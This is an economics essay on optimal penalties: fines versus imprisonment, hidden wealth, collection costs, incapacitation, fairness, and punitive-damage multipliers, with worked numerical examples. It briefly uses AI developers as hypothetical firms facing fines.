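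The objections from juries and fairness are also much weaker here. People object to a fine of thousands of dollars for double parking because it is out of proportion to the act, but few would say that about a company losing its assets after doing $2 trillion of damage. The penalty is still unfair in another way, because if two companies take the same gamble and only one is unlucky, that one loses everything while the other keeps its profits.

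Risk aversion matters less if the state can stop everyone from committing the act. Kaplow showed that the maximal fine is then best even for people who dislike risk, because nobody ends up paying it. This fits an act that no company should ever commit better than an activity that carries a small risk of catastrophe but that society wants some companies to continue, since those companies would face the threat of ruin. Polinsky and Shavell note that a state can avoid this threat by fining only companies that fail to meet a standard of care, provided that courts do not punish careful ones by mistake.

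Marginal deterrence still matters because fines give a company that already expects to lose everything no reason to limit further damage. If an AI developer would lose everything for hiding a security breach, no further fine could discourage it from then releasing a dangerous model. Lowering the fine for a catastrophe would not help, since the company would have even less to lose by causing one. The state can do more by keeping fines for earlier and smaller offences well below the company's wealth.

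## Why fines come before prison

The state can fine an offender up to everything he owns, and it can also imprison him. Someone who expects to lose his whole fortune for hiding a safety failure may still hesitate to do something worse if it would send him to prison. The state therefore has to decide how much of each penalty to use. Becker preferred fines because prison uses up resources. In 1984, Polinsky and Shavell formalized that preference by proving that a state should raise the fine to the limit of the offender's wealth before adding any prison time.

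### Swapping prison time for money

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy combined some time in prison with a fine below the offender's wealth. The state could then shorten the prison term by a small amount, Δx years, and raise the fine by aΔx dollars, the amount the offender would have paid to avoid that time. The expected sanction, p(f + ax), would stay the same.

Offenders compare their gain with the expected sanction, so the same people offend as before, with the same gains and the same harm. The state has not changed p, so it spends the same on catching them. The only term in the social welfare formula that changes is the cost of imprisonment, p(a + b)x for each person who acts, which falls. Society is better off, so the original policy cannot have been the best one. The state can keep making this swap until the prison term reaches zero or the fine reaches the offender's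 wealth.

Suppose an offender owns $50 million and faces a one-in-five chance of conviction. He would pay $5 million to avoid a year in prison, and that year would cost the state $50,000, which is a realistic figure. *On the Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (D'Antoni, Friehe and Tabbach, 2021) cites 2015 costs for American state prisons that range from about $15,000 per inmate in Alabama to about $69,000 in New York.

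| Penalty | Offender's loss if convicted | Expected sanction | Fine revenue | State's prison bill | Social cost of the punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30m fine and 2 years | $40m | $8m | $30m | $0.1m | $10.1m |
| $40m fine | $40m | $8m | $40m | $0 | $0 |

The offender is indifferent between the two penalties, but taxpayers are better off with the larger fine because they collect another $10 million and save $100,000 on prison. For offenders this rich, nearly all the benefit comes from the extra fine. The savings on prison matter much more when the offender is poor. If someone would pay only $20,000 to avoid a year in prison, replacing that year with a $20,000 fine brings in $20,000 and saves the state $50,000 in prison costs.

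The offender in the example still has $10 million after paying a $40 million fine. If an expected sanction of $8 million is too low, the state should take the remaining $10 million before it considers prison. This would raise the expected sanction to $10 million.

If p is fixed at 0.2 and the offence does $8 million of harm, a $40 million fine is enough, so the proof does not mean that every fine should ruin the offender.

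### When prison is worth adding

Shavell (1985) emphasized in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* that prison becomes relevant when the fine needed to deter someone is larger than his assets. In their 2005 survey, Polinsky and Shavell use this point to explain why states imprison people for crimes like theft and robbery. These crimes do a lot of harm, the police solve few of them, and the people who commit them usually have little money. According to a 1998 Justice Department report they cite, almost half of American jail inmates reported incomes below $600 in the month before their arrest.

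But an offender having no money left to take does not by itself justify prison. The swap is a way to improve a policy that already includes a prison term. Whether to include one at all depends on how many people would offend anyway and have to serve it.

Suppose 100 people could each commit an offence, with gains spread evenly from zero to $20 million. Each person owns $30 million, and the other numbers are the same as before. If the state takes everything from each person it convicts, the expected fine is $6 million. The 30 people with the least to gain obey the law and the other 70 offend. Adding four years in prison raises the expected sanction to $10 million, which deters another 20.

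If each offence does $10 million of harm, the four-year term costs about five times what it saves. The 20 people it deters would have gained $8 million each on average, so preventing their offences saves a net $2 million each, or $40 million in all. Fifty people still offend, and the state convicts ten of them. Each prison term costs the prisoner and the state $20.2 million between them, for a total of $202 million.

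A larger harm raises the value of deterrence without raising the cost of prison. If each offence does $1 billion of harm, the same prison term still deters 20 people and costs $202 million, but preventing their offences is now worth about $19.8 billion.

Polinsky and Shavell's survey gives a general test for whether the state should add a small amount of prison to a maximal fine. They derive it for a state that catches everyone. With a chance of detection p, it becomes

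(H − pW) × (the number of offences that a short term prevents) > p(a + b)x × (the number who still offend).

The left-hand side is the net harm that the prison term prevents, as in the earlier formula for the best p, and the right-hand side is the cost of imprisoning those who offend anyway. In the example, prison passes the test if the harm from each offence exceeds about $20 million.

The test is reliable for short terms but can be misleading for long ones. The table below shows the effects of different terms in the example. Social welfare here leaves out the cost of detection, which is the same in every row.

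| Prison term | People who offend | Total years served | Prison cost | Welfare if H = $10m | Welfare if H = $15m | Welfare if H = $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 | $0 | +$210m | −$140m | −$69.1bn |
| 4 years | 50 | 40 | $202m | +$48m | −$202m | −$49.5bn |
| 9 years | 25 | 45 | $227m | −$40m | −$165m | −$24.8bn |
| 12 years | 10 | 24 | $121m | −$31m | −$81m | −$9.9bn |
| 14 years | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

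When the harm is $15 million, a short prison term fails the test, and even a four-year term leaves society worse off than no prison. But a 14-year term is the best policy in the table. It raises the expected sanction to $20 million, the most anyone could gain from the offense, so nobody offends.

Longer sentences do not always mean more time served. Raising the term from zero to four years adds 40 years of prison time in total, but raising it from nine years to 14 removes 45, because fewer people offend. The economist Robert Cooter suggested to Polinsky and Shavell that the best level of deterrence depends on how this total changes. Some underdeterrence is best if longer terms increase it, and some overdeterrence is best if they reduce it. The 14-year term in the $15 million case overdeters, since it stops 25 people whose gains would have exceeded the harm. A nine-year term would let them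 act, producing $62.5 million in net gains, but the state would have to imprison five of them at a cost of $227 million.

In the example, the best term is always either zero or 14 years. Polinsky and Shavell's formulas for the best prison term assume that an intermediate length is best, at the point where a slightly longer term would cost as much as it was worth. D'Antoni and colleagues show that this point is often the worst choice. Their result applies whenever each increase in the sanction deters a larger share of the people who still offend than the last increase did. This is true of the example, where raising the expected sanction by $1 million deters five of 70 people when the only penalty is the fine, but five of ten when there is also a 12-year term.

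They also show that prison cannot be worth adding if the people the fine fails to deter do more good than harm. In the example, those 70 people gain an average of $13 million each. If the harm is $10 million, society is better off when they offend, and no prison term improves on the fine alone. If the harm is $15 million, they do more harm than good, and a long enough term is worthwhile. A 14-year term therefore becomes worth threatening at a harm of $13 million, well below the $20 million at which a short term passes Polinsky and Shavell's test.

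This result depends heavily on how gains vary among offenders. *Optimal Imprisonment with General Enforcement of Law* (D'Antoni, Friehe and Tabbach, 2022) lists cases in which an intermediate prison term could still be best. A few people might gain enormously from offending, some might break the law by mistake, and others might not weigh costs and benefits at all. In each case, some people keep offending however long the sentence is, and the state must pay to imprison them.

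### A threat that nobody has to carry out

A 14-year sentence costs nothing in the example because the threat of it deters everyone, so nobody ever serves it. Shavell (2003) points out in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* that the length of such a sentence doesn't affect its cost. A 20-year sentence would also cost nothing, provided that it deterred everyone and courts made no mistakes.

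A prison threat that deters everyone also saves money on detection. A $30 million fine could deter everyone without that threat if p were two-thirds, because the expected fine would then be $20 million. But if each extra percentage point of detection cost $2.5 million, as it did for the regulator in the earlier example, raising p from 0.2 to two-thirds would cost about $117 million.

A state can threaten prison without imprisoning anyone, even when it wants some people to commit the act. So far, the example has used strict liability, under which the state punishes anyone it catches causing harm, whatever they gained from it. Under a fault-based rule, it punishes only those who should not have acted. When the harm is $15 million, the state could exempt the 25 people whose gains exceed the harm and threaten the other 75 with 14 years in prison. Only the 25 would act, society would gain $62.5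 million, and nobody would go to prison. Polinsky and Shavell conclude in their survey that if fines alone cannot make people obey a fault-based rule, adding the threat of prison is always worthwhile, as long as courts make no mistakes.

Under strict liability, a court needs to know only how much harm the offender caused, but under a fault-based rule it also needs to know what the offender gained or what precautions it should have taken. A company usually knows both better than a court does.

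Shavell also concludes that a state should not punish people whom no penalty could have deterred. Suppose an act does 100 units of harm and the harshest penalty available is as bad as losing 50. Someone who would gain 40 from the act should face a penalty of at least 40, because it will stop him. Someone who would gain 70 will act whatever the penalty. Imprisoning him would add the cost of prison to the harm already done and prevent nothing. Shavell sets aside here the fact that a person in prison cannot offend again.

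In practice, a court cannot tell these two people apart. If it threatens both, it will have to punish the one who gains 70, and if it threatens neither, both will offend. Shavell (1987) argues in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* that courts with perfect information would never impose costly penalties like prison, but real courts will have to.

The size of the harm determines how much these failures matter. Suppose that ten of the 100 people in the example would offend whatever the penalty, and that the gains of the other 90 still range evenly from zero to $20 million. The state would convict two of the ten, and a 14-year term for each would cost about $141 million in total. If each offence did $15 million of harm, deterring the other 90 would be worth only $126 million, so the state should not add prison. At $1 billion of harm per offence, deterring them would be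 worth about $62 billion, far more than the two prison terms would cost. A state should therefore be much more willing to threaten prison for catastrophic acts, even if some people will ignore the threat.

### Rich and poor offenders

The substitution proof applies separately to rich and poor offenders, so the state should take all of any offender's wealth before sending him to prison.

This seems to imply that prison is mainly for the poor. For an expected sanction of $8 million when p is 0.2, the state needs a penalty worth $40 million. Someone with $50 million can pay all of it, while someone with $30 million has to pay all $30 million and serve two years. Becker drew this conclusion too, writing that offenders who can afford the fine should face no other punishment, and that the state should punish the others partly in some other way.

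But the state might also want to deter rich and poor people to different degrees, because a rich person would usually pay more to avoid a year in prison. If a rich person would pay $10 million and a poor person $5 million, two years deter the rich person as much as four years deter the poor one. This is a reason to give the rich shorter sentences. Because the state pays for fewer years, prison is also a cheaper way to deter the rich, which is a reason to deter them more strongly and perhaps to give them longer sentences. Polinsky and Shavell show that either effect can be larger when prison is the only penalty.

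D'Antoni and colleagues go further and argue that the state should often threaten prison only for the rich. A large fine already deters most rich people, so the state would have to imprison few of them. For example, suppose the offence does $17 million of harm and the law allows at most four years in prison.

| | Poorer group | Richer group |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | $30m | $60m |
| What a person would pay to avoid a year in prison | $5m | $10m |
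| Expected sanction with the fine alone | $6m | $12m |
| Expected sanction with the fine and 4 years | $10m | $20m |
| People out of 100 who offend with the fine alone | 70 | 40 |
| People out of 100 who offend with the fine and 4 years | 50 | 0 |
| Change in social welfare from adding 4 years | −$22m | +$40m |

Threatening the richer group with four years in prison deters all of them, so none goes to prison. The same threat to the poorer group prevents 20 offences, but society bears the cost of imprisoning ten people. The state should therefore threaten only the rich with prison, even though they can pay larger fines.

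This conclusion depends on the limit on sentences. If the law allowed 14 years, the state could deter everyone in both groups and would have nobody to imprison. The conclusion also assumes that courts can see how much an offender owns. Otherwise, a rich person could hide his money and be treated as poor.

Waldfogel (1995), in *Evidence on Federal Fraud Offenders*, found that American courts gave longer prison terms to people whose frauds did more harm and larger fines to people who could pay more. Those who paid larger fines also received shorter prison terms. This suggests that judges substitute fines for prison time, as the theory recommends. It is weaker evidence that they take all of an offender's money first, since a judge who took half of each offender's wealth and shortened the prison term to match would produce the same pattern.

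### What the proof assumes

Polinsky and Shavell find that fines should come before prison even when people dislike risk. Shortening the prison term and raising the fine to match leaves a convicted offender exactly as badly off as before. His chance of conviction doesn't change either, so he faces the same gamble, and the state saves the cost of the prison time.

Replacing prison time with a larger fine works even if an offender would suffer far more from losing his last few dollars than from losing his first million. A small additional fine might then be as bad for him as a year in prison. The state would collect only that small fine, but it would still be better off because it would not have to pay for the year of prison. Chu and Jiang (1993), in *Are Fines More Efficient Than Imprisonment*, nevertheless call the belief that fines should come first "wrong". They argue that prison combined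 with a smaller fine may deter more efficiently when people of different wealth choose among crimes of varying seriousness.

The swap can be worthwhile even when fines cost something to collect. In the first example, replacing two years in prison with another $10 million in fines saves $10.1 million, so the state should do it unless collecting the extra money would cost more than that. Collection costs could become a serious obstacle when an offender hides his assets, because each additional dollar is then harder to find. Hidden wealth also makes it hard for a court to know when it has reached the limit of what he can pay.

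Polinsky and Shavell assume that prison terms have no upper limit and that people care as much about years in the distant future as about years close at hand. These assumptions matter more for the threat of a long sentence than for the swap. If the 100 people in the example discounted the future at 5 percent a year, a 14-year term would be as bad for them as losing $52 million, not $70 million. About 18 of them would still offend, and the state would need a term of around 23 years to deter everyone.

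The proof also assumes that the person who pays the fine is the person who would have gone to prison. This is usually false when the offender is a company. If a court cuts a manager's prison term by two years and adds $10 million to his company's fine, the manager gains and the shareholders lose. A manager who expects this might take a risk that the longer sentence would have discouraged, unless the shareholders can make him bear the loss by cutting his pay or firing him. The proof therefore shows that a court should take a manager's own money before it imprisons him, but not that it should take all of the company's money first.

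## When the fine-first rule weakens

The case for taking all of an offender's money before imprisoning him assumes that the state knows how much he has and can collect it cheaply, and that prison does nothing except deter. When one of these assumptions fails, prison is occasionally better than a fine even for someone who still has money. More often, the state has to combine fines with the threat of prison while the offender still has money left.

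### Making the rich admit they can pay

People can hide wealth by hoarding cash, giving it to relatives or moving it offshore, and firms can shift it to related companies. Polinsky (2006), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment When Wealth is Unobservable*, studied a state that cannot tell rich offenders from poor ones. The state can threaten all offenders with prison if they do not pay the fine, and make the term long enough that the rich would rather pay.

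Suppose an offence does $100,000 of harm and the state catches one offender in four, so it wants a fine of $400,000. One offender owns $1 million and another owns $50,000, and each considers a year in prison as bad as losing $100,000. The state lets each choose either to pay the full fine or to pay $50,000 and serve a prison term.

| Term for those who do not pay in full | Rich offender's loss if he pays | Rich offender's loss if he claims to own $50,000 | What he does | Poor offender's loss |
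|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $50,000 | Hides his money | $50,000 |
| 2 years | $400,000 | $250,000 | Hides his money and serves | $250,000 |
| 4 years | $400,000 | $450,000 | Pays | $450,000 |

The rich offender pays the fine only if the alternative is a prison term of at least three and a half years. The poor offender cannot pay, so he serves the term, and his imprisonment makes the threat to the rich offender credible.

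Whether the threat of prison is worthwhile depends on how many people are rich and how many are poor. Suppose gains range evenly from zero to $200,000, and a year in prison costs the state $50,000. Without the threat, everyone claims to own $50,000 and faces an expected fine of only $12,500. Threatening a term of three and a half years raises the expected sanction to $100,000 and deters about 44 more people out of every 100. That deterrence is worth about $1.9 million per 100 people, rich or poor, but imprisoning the poor people who offend anyway costs about $6.6 million per 100 poor people. The state should therefore make the threat only if there are at least two and a half rich people for every poor one, or if the harm is much larger.

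Here the order of fines before prison is less clear. The state threatens the rich offender with prison while he still has $600,000, but he never goes to prison. The longest available prison term, rather than his wealth, also limits how much the state can fine him. If the law allowed no more than four years, he would refuse to pay more than $450,000 even if he owned $1 billion.

Polinsky found that hidden wealth does no harm if the state would have used both fines and prison anyway. In his model, poor offenders then face a heavier total penalty than rich ones, so the rich would rather pay a large fine than be treated as poor.

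The state can also audit people who say they cannot pay. Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine for lying about one's wealth is the original fine divided by the chance of an audit. If the state audits one claim in four, someone who hides his money to avoid a $400,000 fine should pay $1.6 million if an audit catches him. But the rich offender has only $1 million, so the state would have to audit at least 40 percent of claims to deter him from lying. Because audits are expensive, Polinsky and Shavell recommend a somewhat lower fine for the offence itself, so that fewer people are tempted to lie.

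The threat of prison does seem to make more people pay. *Institutional Requirements for Effective Imposition of Fines* (Piehl and Williams, 2011) describes an experiment by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski in which 35 to 40 percent of people threatened with jail paid in full, compared with 13 percent of a control group. Most of those threatened still did not pay in full, perhaps because they had no money or doubted that anyone would jail them. Piehl and Williams also report that American courts that tried basing fines on income in the 1980s could usually work out an offender's income quickly. But hidden wealth is probably a larger problem with business owners than with people who live on wages.

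Levitt (1997), in *Incentive compatibility constraints as an explanation for the use of prison sentences*, had already used this difficulty to explain why courts imprison so many people when the standard theory favors fines. Offenders can always say they are too poor to pay, so in effect the state has to tell them to pay or go to jail. Levitt added that much of a person's wealth may be human capital, the skills that let him earn money. A court cannot seize a surgeon's training, but it can stop him from using it by imprisoning him. Levitt also argued that mandatory sentencing guidelines make matters worse because they stop judges from adjusting penalties to individual offenders.

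Most people in American jails are poor, but this is weak evidence for or against Levitt. The poor would serve time under a pay-or-serve threat, and they would also serve time under the standard theory because the state can collect so little from them in fines.

### How hiding money shifts prison to the poor

D'Antoni and colleagues disagree with Polinsky about how much hidden wealth weakens the fine-first rule. In their model, a state that can see what people own often does best to threaten the rich with the longest possible prison term and the poor with none. The total penalty then rises with wealth, which gives the rich a reason to pose as poor.

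In the earlier example with two groups and a four-year limit on sentences, members of the poorer group owned $30 million each and would pay $5 million to avoid a year in prison. Members of the richer group owned $60 million each and would pay $10 million. Gains from the offense ranged evenly from zero to $20 million, and the state convicted one offender in five. If the state cannot see wealth, a rich offender facing a $60 million fine and four years in prison will claim to own $30 million and avoid both the prison term and half the fine. The state's best option is to threaten four years in prison for anyone who pays only $30 million and no prison for anyone who pays $60 million.

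| | Wealth visible | Wealth hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the poorer group | $30m | $30m and 4 years |
| Penalty for the richer group | $60m and 4 years | $60m |
| Expected sanction for the poorer group | $6m | $10m |
| Expected sanction for the richer group | $20m | $12m |
| Poorer people out of 100 who offend | 70 | 50 |
| Richer people out of 100 who offend | 0 | 40 |
| People who go to prison | 0 | 10, all from the poorer group |
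| Social welfare, before detection costs | −$280m | −$342m |

When wealth is hidden, a $30 million fine plus four years in prison is as bad as losing $50 million for a poorer offender and $70 million for a rich one posing as poor. The rich offender therefore pays the $60 million instead. The threat of prison has moved from the rich to the poor, and society is $62 million worse off.

D'Antoni and colleagues assume that a year in prison is equally bad for everyone. The total penalty can then never rise with wealth when wealth is hidden, and they show that the best policy uses at most two levels of total penalty, however many levels of wealth there are. Polinsky reached a milder conclusion because he assumed that an intermediate prison term is best for each group. The disagreement therefore depends on how gains vary among offenders, which also determined whether a short prison term could be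 worthwhile.

D'Antoni, Friehe and Tabbach say in the published version of *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment Revisited* (2022) that accounting for hidden wealth brings the theory's advice into line with what states actually do. This supports their model only slightly, because Becker's simpler account also fits a world in which the rich pay and the poor go to prison. The fine-first order is also less clear-cut in their model. Prison still makes up for a poor offender's small fine, but rich offenders often pay less than they own.

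### What it costs to collect

Collecting a fine can cost more than the fine brings in. Piehl and Williams cite a British review that put the cost of collecting an £80 fine at £91, and an official in Orange County, California, who said collection there cost roughly ten times what it raised. These are old figures for small fines. Piehl and Williams argue that such fines can still save money overall if the alternative is prison.

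Their argument can be made exact by extending the swap between prison and money. Suppose the state replaces a year in prison with a fine that is equally bad for the offender, *a* dollars. Society saves *a* + *b*, the cost of the year to the prisoner and to the state, so the fine is better as long as collecting each dollar costs less than

(a + b)/a = 1 + b/a.

For someone who would pay $20,000 to avoid a year in prison that costs the state $50,000, the limit is a cost of $3.50 per dollar collected, and for someone who would pay $5 million, it is $1.01. The British fine cost about £1.14 per pound collected, which is acceptable for the first person but too much for the second. Orange County's fines would cost too much for both, unless the prison terms they replaced were much harsher than the fines.

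The cost of a case probably does not grow in proportion to the fine, so large fines usually cost little per dollar collected. The exception is money that a rich offender has hidden well. A court might collect his first $40 million for almost nothing and then have to spend $2 million to recover each further million from offshore accounts. At that point it should stop collecting and consider prison, even though the fine-first rule would normally take the rest of his money first.

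Collection also depends on officials' effort. In Snohomish County, Washington, clerks began sending offenders monthly statements and holding hearings for those who fell behind. In a sample of 100 cases, 16 percent of offenders paid in full, three times the rate among similar offenders whose accounts the state managed.

### Fining for revenue

The Snohomish program cost the county $85,000 and brought in $146,000, but $61,000 of that was a state grant. Piehl and Williams point out that without the grant the county would only have broken even. County officials still called the program a success because the county itself came out ahead. In *Whom Should We Punish, and How?*, Hylton asks more broadly whether fines should fund the criminal justice system at all.

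A state that depends on fines may choose the penalty that raises the most money. Suppose 100 people have gains spread evenly from zero to $20 million, all can afford any fine the state chooses, and the state catches one offender in five. A $50 million fine raises the most revenue, $500 million, and half of them offend. If each offence does $18 million of harm, the fine should be $90 million, which would deter 90 people but raise only $180 million. A state that wanted revenue would keep the fine at $50 million and let 40 more people offend. If each offence did only $2 million of harm, the right fine would be $10 million, but the same state would still charge $50 million, because the fine that raises the most revenue does not depend on the harm.

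A prison sentence costs the state money, so it gives a revenue-minded government no reason to want more offenders. Dittmann (2006), whom D'Antoni and colleagues cite, found that mandatory imprisonment can be the best choice when policymakers care about their budget as well as social welfare. Prison can therefore come before fines, although paying fines into a fund that the enforcing agency does not control might remove the revenue motive more cheaply.

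### Confinement and disgrace

Prison can also prevent harm by incapacitation, which means removing someone from a position where he could do more harm. If incapacitation is the only goal, Polinsky and Shavell's rule is to keep a person in prison as long as the harm he would do each year if free exceeds the yearly cost of holding him. Unlike a sentence meant to deter, this sentence does not depend on the chance of catching him. Taken literally, the rule would also justify imprisoning a dangerous person who has not yet committed a crime.

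Some evidence suggests that incapacitation reduces crime. *Deterrence and Incapacitation Models of Criminal Punishment* (Miceli, 2009) describes Kessler and Levitt's study of a California law that lengthened sentences for certain serious crimes. Offenders would have been in prison at first even without the longer sentences, so any immediate drop in crime had to come from deterrence. The affected crimes fell faster than others in the first year. After three years they had fallen twice as much, which suggests that incapacitation contributed, although some offenders may have learned about the law late.

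Miceli combined deterrence and incapacitation in a model where people have repeated opportunities to offend. He found that the state should still not use prison if offenders can afford the optimal fine. Anyone who offends and pays that fine must gain more than the harm he does, so locking him up would prevent acts that are worth allowing. When offenders are too poor to pay it and some still commit offences that do more harm than good, the best prison term is longer than deterrence alone would justify, because prison also prevents further offences of that kind.

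In this model, fines still come before prison. The order reverses for a rich person whom no fine would deter, such as someone who attacks people in a rage, even if he can pay for every assault.

Companies are easier to incapacitate than people. Polinsky and Shavell note that a state can take away a business's right to operate in some field, just as it can take away a driver's license. Fear that a company will do further harm is therefore a reason to stop the activity, but not by itself a reason to imprison anyone.

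Prison also carries stigma, the disgrace of having been punished. According to Piehl and Williams, some critics of Britain's expanded use of fines thought the fines worked more like a tax and did too little to show that the behavior was unacceptable. But a fine imposed for a crime can carry stigma too. Posner (1985), in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, remarks that even a fine is not a purely monetary sanction.

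If prison carries a stigma that fines do not, the state can make up the difference with a larger fine, as long as the offender can pay it. Suppose he would pay $5 million to avoid a year in prison and another $3 million to avoid being known as a former prisoner. An $8 million fine deters him as much as the year in prison and also raises money for the state. Stigma matters more once his money is gone. A sentence of a few days could then impose most of the disgrace at little cost to the state, though the harm to the offender still counts as harm to society.

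In one case, the disgrace or expense of prison could justify using it before the offender's money runs out. D'Antoni and Galbiati (2007), which D'Antoni and colleagues also cite, considered a government that knows more than the public about how harmful an act is. The government may choose a costly punishment to show that its warning is sincere. A fine might not convince people, since a government could impose one just to raise money. Prison then comes before fines because its expense makes the warning believable.

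### The rich pay and the poor go to prison

A state that puts fines first lets rich offenders keep their freedom and jails poor ones for the same act. Becker anticipated this complaint and replied that prison would then work like a debtors' prison, except that the debtors would owe money to victims who, unlike lenders, never agreed to lend it and had no chance to take precautions. Markets involve a similar distinction, since people congratulate a rich man for buying a car, but a court may imprison a poor man for stealing one. Becker likened the purchase to a theft followed by a fine equal to the car's price.

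The comparison leaves out the owner's consent. A buyer must offer a price the seller will accept, while a thief who pays a fine takes the car at whatever value a court puts on it. Posner considers this difference the main reason for criminal law. He argues that the law should make people who want a car bargain for it instead of taking it and paying later. Becker's reply is more convincing for pollution or dangerous driving, where nobody could bargain with all the potential victims in advance.

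Becker also thought that a prison term imposed in place of a fine should be less burdensome than the fine, because prison costs society more. He complained that New York law in 1965 allowed up to a year in jail or a fine of at most $1,000 for the same class of offence, which put a very low value on a year of someone's life. But if the state cannot observe offenders' wealth, a lighter punishment for people who do not pay gives the rich a reason not to pay. In the example with the $400,000 fine, the rich offender would choose two years in prison over paying.

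Piehl and Williams cite two Supreme Court cases, *Williams v. Illinois* (1970) and *Tate v. Short* (1971), that protect poor defendants from long imprisonment for being unable to pay a fine. To apply that protection only to defendants who are really poor, a court has to find out what each defendant owns, which is difficult.

Some people would solve the fairness problem by giving rich and poor offenders the same prison sentence. According to Miceli, Lott (1987) suggested that a desire for equal treatment helps explain why states use prison so much. Equal prison sentences would reverse the fine-first order, because the state would imprison people who could have paid a fine. The poor would serve the same time as before, but the rich could no longer avoid prison by paying.

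Becker's proposal to let people pay fines in instalments does more for the poor. Suppose the offender with $50,000 could also pay $20,000 a year for ten years. Ignoring interest, he would pay $250,000 in all, and a year and a half in prison would make up the rest of the $400,000 penalty. He would serve two years less, saving him and the state a combined $300,000. A rich offender who posed as poor would face the same instalments and the same prison term, so he would gain nothing.

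## Dividing the harm by the chance of being held liable

The $400,000 penalty in the example of the rich and poor offenders came from dividing $100,000 of harm by a one-in-four chance of catching the offender. Lawyers and economists call the factor of four a multiplier. Courts can apply the same rule in civil lawsuits, where the victims bring the case and p is the chance that the injurer pays. Compensatory damages make up for the victims' loss. American courts sometimes add punitive damages, and the multiplier is one way to set their size.

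### Where the multiplier comes from

Suppose a company that does harm H has to pay an amount D with probability p. Its expected payment is pD. For the company to take the whole harm into account, pD must equal H, so the total payment should be

D = H/p.

Compensation already accounts for H of this, which leaves punitive damages of

H/p − H = H(1 − p)/p.

If the harm is $10 million and p is 0.25, the company should pay $40 million in total, of which $30 million is punitive. Its expected payment is then a quarter of $40 million, which equals the harm.

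| p | Multiplier (1/p) | Total payment | Punitive part | Punitive part as a multiple of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10m | $0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | $12.5m | $2.5m | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $20m | $10m | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | $40m | $30m | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | $100m | $90m | 9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | $1bn | $990m | 99 |

The multiplier depends on p, the chance of being held liable for a harm, and not on q, the chance that a dangerous act causes harm. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, gives the example of a firm with a 1 percent risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. The expected harm is $60,000. If the firm always has to pay for a leak, its expected payment is also $60,000, so no multiplier is needed even though leaks are rare. If it has to pay for only one leak in four, its expected payment falls to $15,000, and a multiplier of four brings it back to $60,000.

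The exact multiplier matters less under a fault-based rule. Polinsky and Shavell imagine someone who could prevent $1,000 of harm by spending $700 on a precaution, and who faces a 25 percent chance of detection if he doesn't. Dividing the harm by that chance gives a fine of $4,000, but any fine above $2,800 would persuade him to take the precaution. Even a $40,000 fine wouldn't make him too careful, because he can avoid it by taking the precaution. But if courts make mistakes, a careful firm might still be held liable. It then has a reason to spend more on safety as the penalty rises, so a penalty that is too high can lead it to spend too much.

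### Outrage and wealth

American courts award punitive damages for conduct they find outrageous. CALI's *Punitive Damages*, a chapter in a law textbook, says that courts look for behavior that is "wanton and willful" or that "shocks the conscience". Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued instead that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Under this test, a company that carelessly poisons a river in front of television cameras should pay only compensation, however angry people are, but it should pay more if it does the same damage through a buried pipe, because it might have got away with it.

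Outrageous conduct often comes with a low chance of being held liable, since hiding a danger is wrong and also likely to help a firm avoid liability. In such cases, courts that punish conduct for being outrageous may reach the right result for a different reason. Polinsky and Shavell also make an exception for malice, where punitive damages can take away a gain that society does not want to count as a benefit. This exception seldom applies to a firm trying to save money on safety.

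Their view of wealth is just as far from ordinary practice. They set it out in a brief filed with the Cato Institute (2006) in support of Philip Morris, after an Oregon jury awarded a smoker's widow $821,485 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. It might take $5,000 to stop a rich man from destroying his neighbor's flower garden out of spite, and only $500 to stop a man of modest means, because the rich man cares less about money but is just as spiteful. But a rich man and a poor man would both buy a $100 safety device to avoid paying $200 in damages, and so would a firm with profits in the billions.

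Penalties that rise with wealth would also burden large firms twice, because they would pay larger awards and pay them more often. In the brief's example, each punitive award equals 1 percent of a firm's net worth, and firms commit one punishable wrong for every $100 million they own. A firm worth $100 million would lose 1 percent of its net worth, while a firm worth $1 billion would commit ten wrongs and lose 10 percent. The larger firm might split itself into subsidiaries in response.

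Polinsky and Shavell disagree with the view that large firms need large penalties to get senior managers' attention. They argue that a grocery chain that expects to pay when a customer slips has every reason to delegate the inspection of wet floors to an assistant store manager. This argument is persuasive for wet floors but less so for decisions that only senior managers can make, such as whether to postpone a profitable product.

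The argument also assumes that the firm can pay. A firm's wealth limits how much damages can deter it, as it does with fines, but that limit is not a reason for a court to increase damages.

Polinsky and Shavell point out another difficulty with punishing a firm for the sake of punishment. The people responsible may have retired or be hard to identify, so shareholders and customers bear the cost instead.

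### When the chance of liability depends on conduct

So far p has been the same however the firm behaves. Craswell's main objection to the multiplier is that careful firms are usually less likely to be held liable than careless ones. Prosecutors may leave a firm alone if it seems to be trying to prevent harm, and courts may be more likely to believe it.

Suppose the firm in his example can change its operations so that a leak would do $5 million of damage instead of $6 million. The risk of a leak stays at 1 percent, so the change reduces expected harm by $10,000, and the firm should make it if it costs less than that. If p, the chance of being held liable, is 25 percent with or without the change, the firm saves only $2,500 in expected damages, and a multiplier of four corrects the incentive. But if the change also lowers p to 10 percent, the firm's expected payment falls from $15,000 to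 $5,000. That saving equals the reduction in expected harm, so the firm's incentive is right without a multiplier.

| p without the change | p with the change | What the firm saves with no multiplier | 1/p | Best uniform multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | $2,500 | 4 | 4 |
| 25% | 20% | $5,000 | 4 to 5 | 2 |
| 25% | 10% | $10,000 | 4 to 10 | 1 |
| 25% | 5% | $12,500 | 4 to 20 | 0.8 |

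In the last row, even full compensation would make the firm too careful. In the third row, if a court applied a multiplier of four to everybody, the change would save the firm $40,000, four times what it is worth to society.

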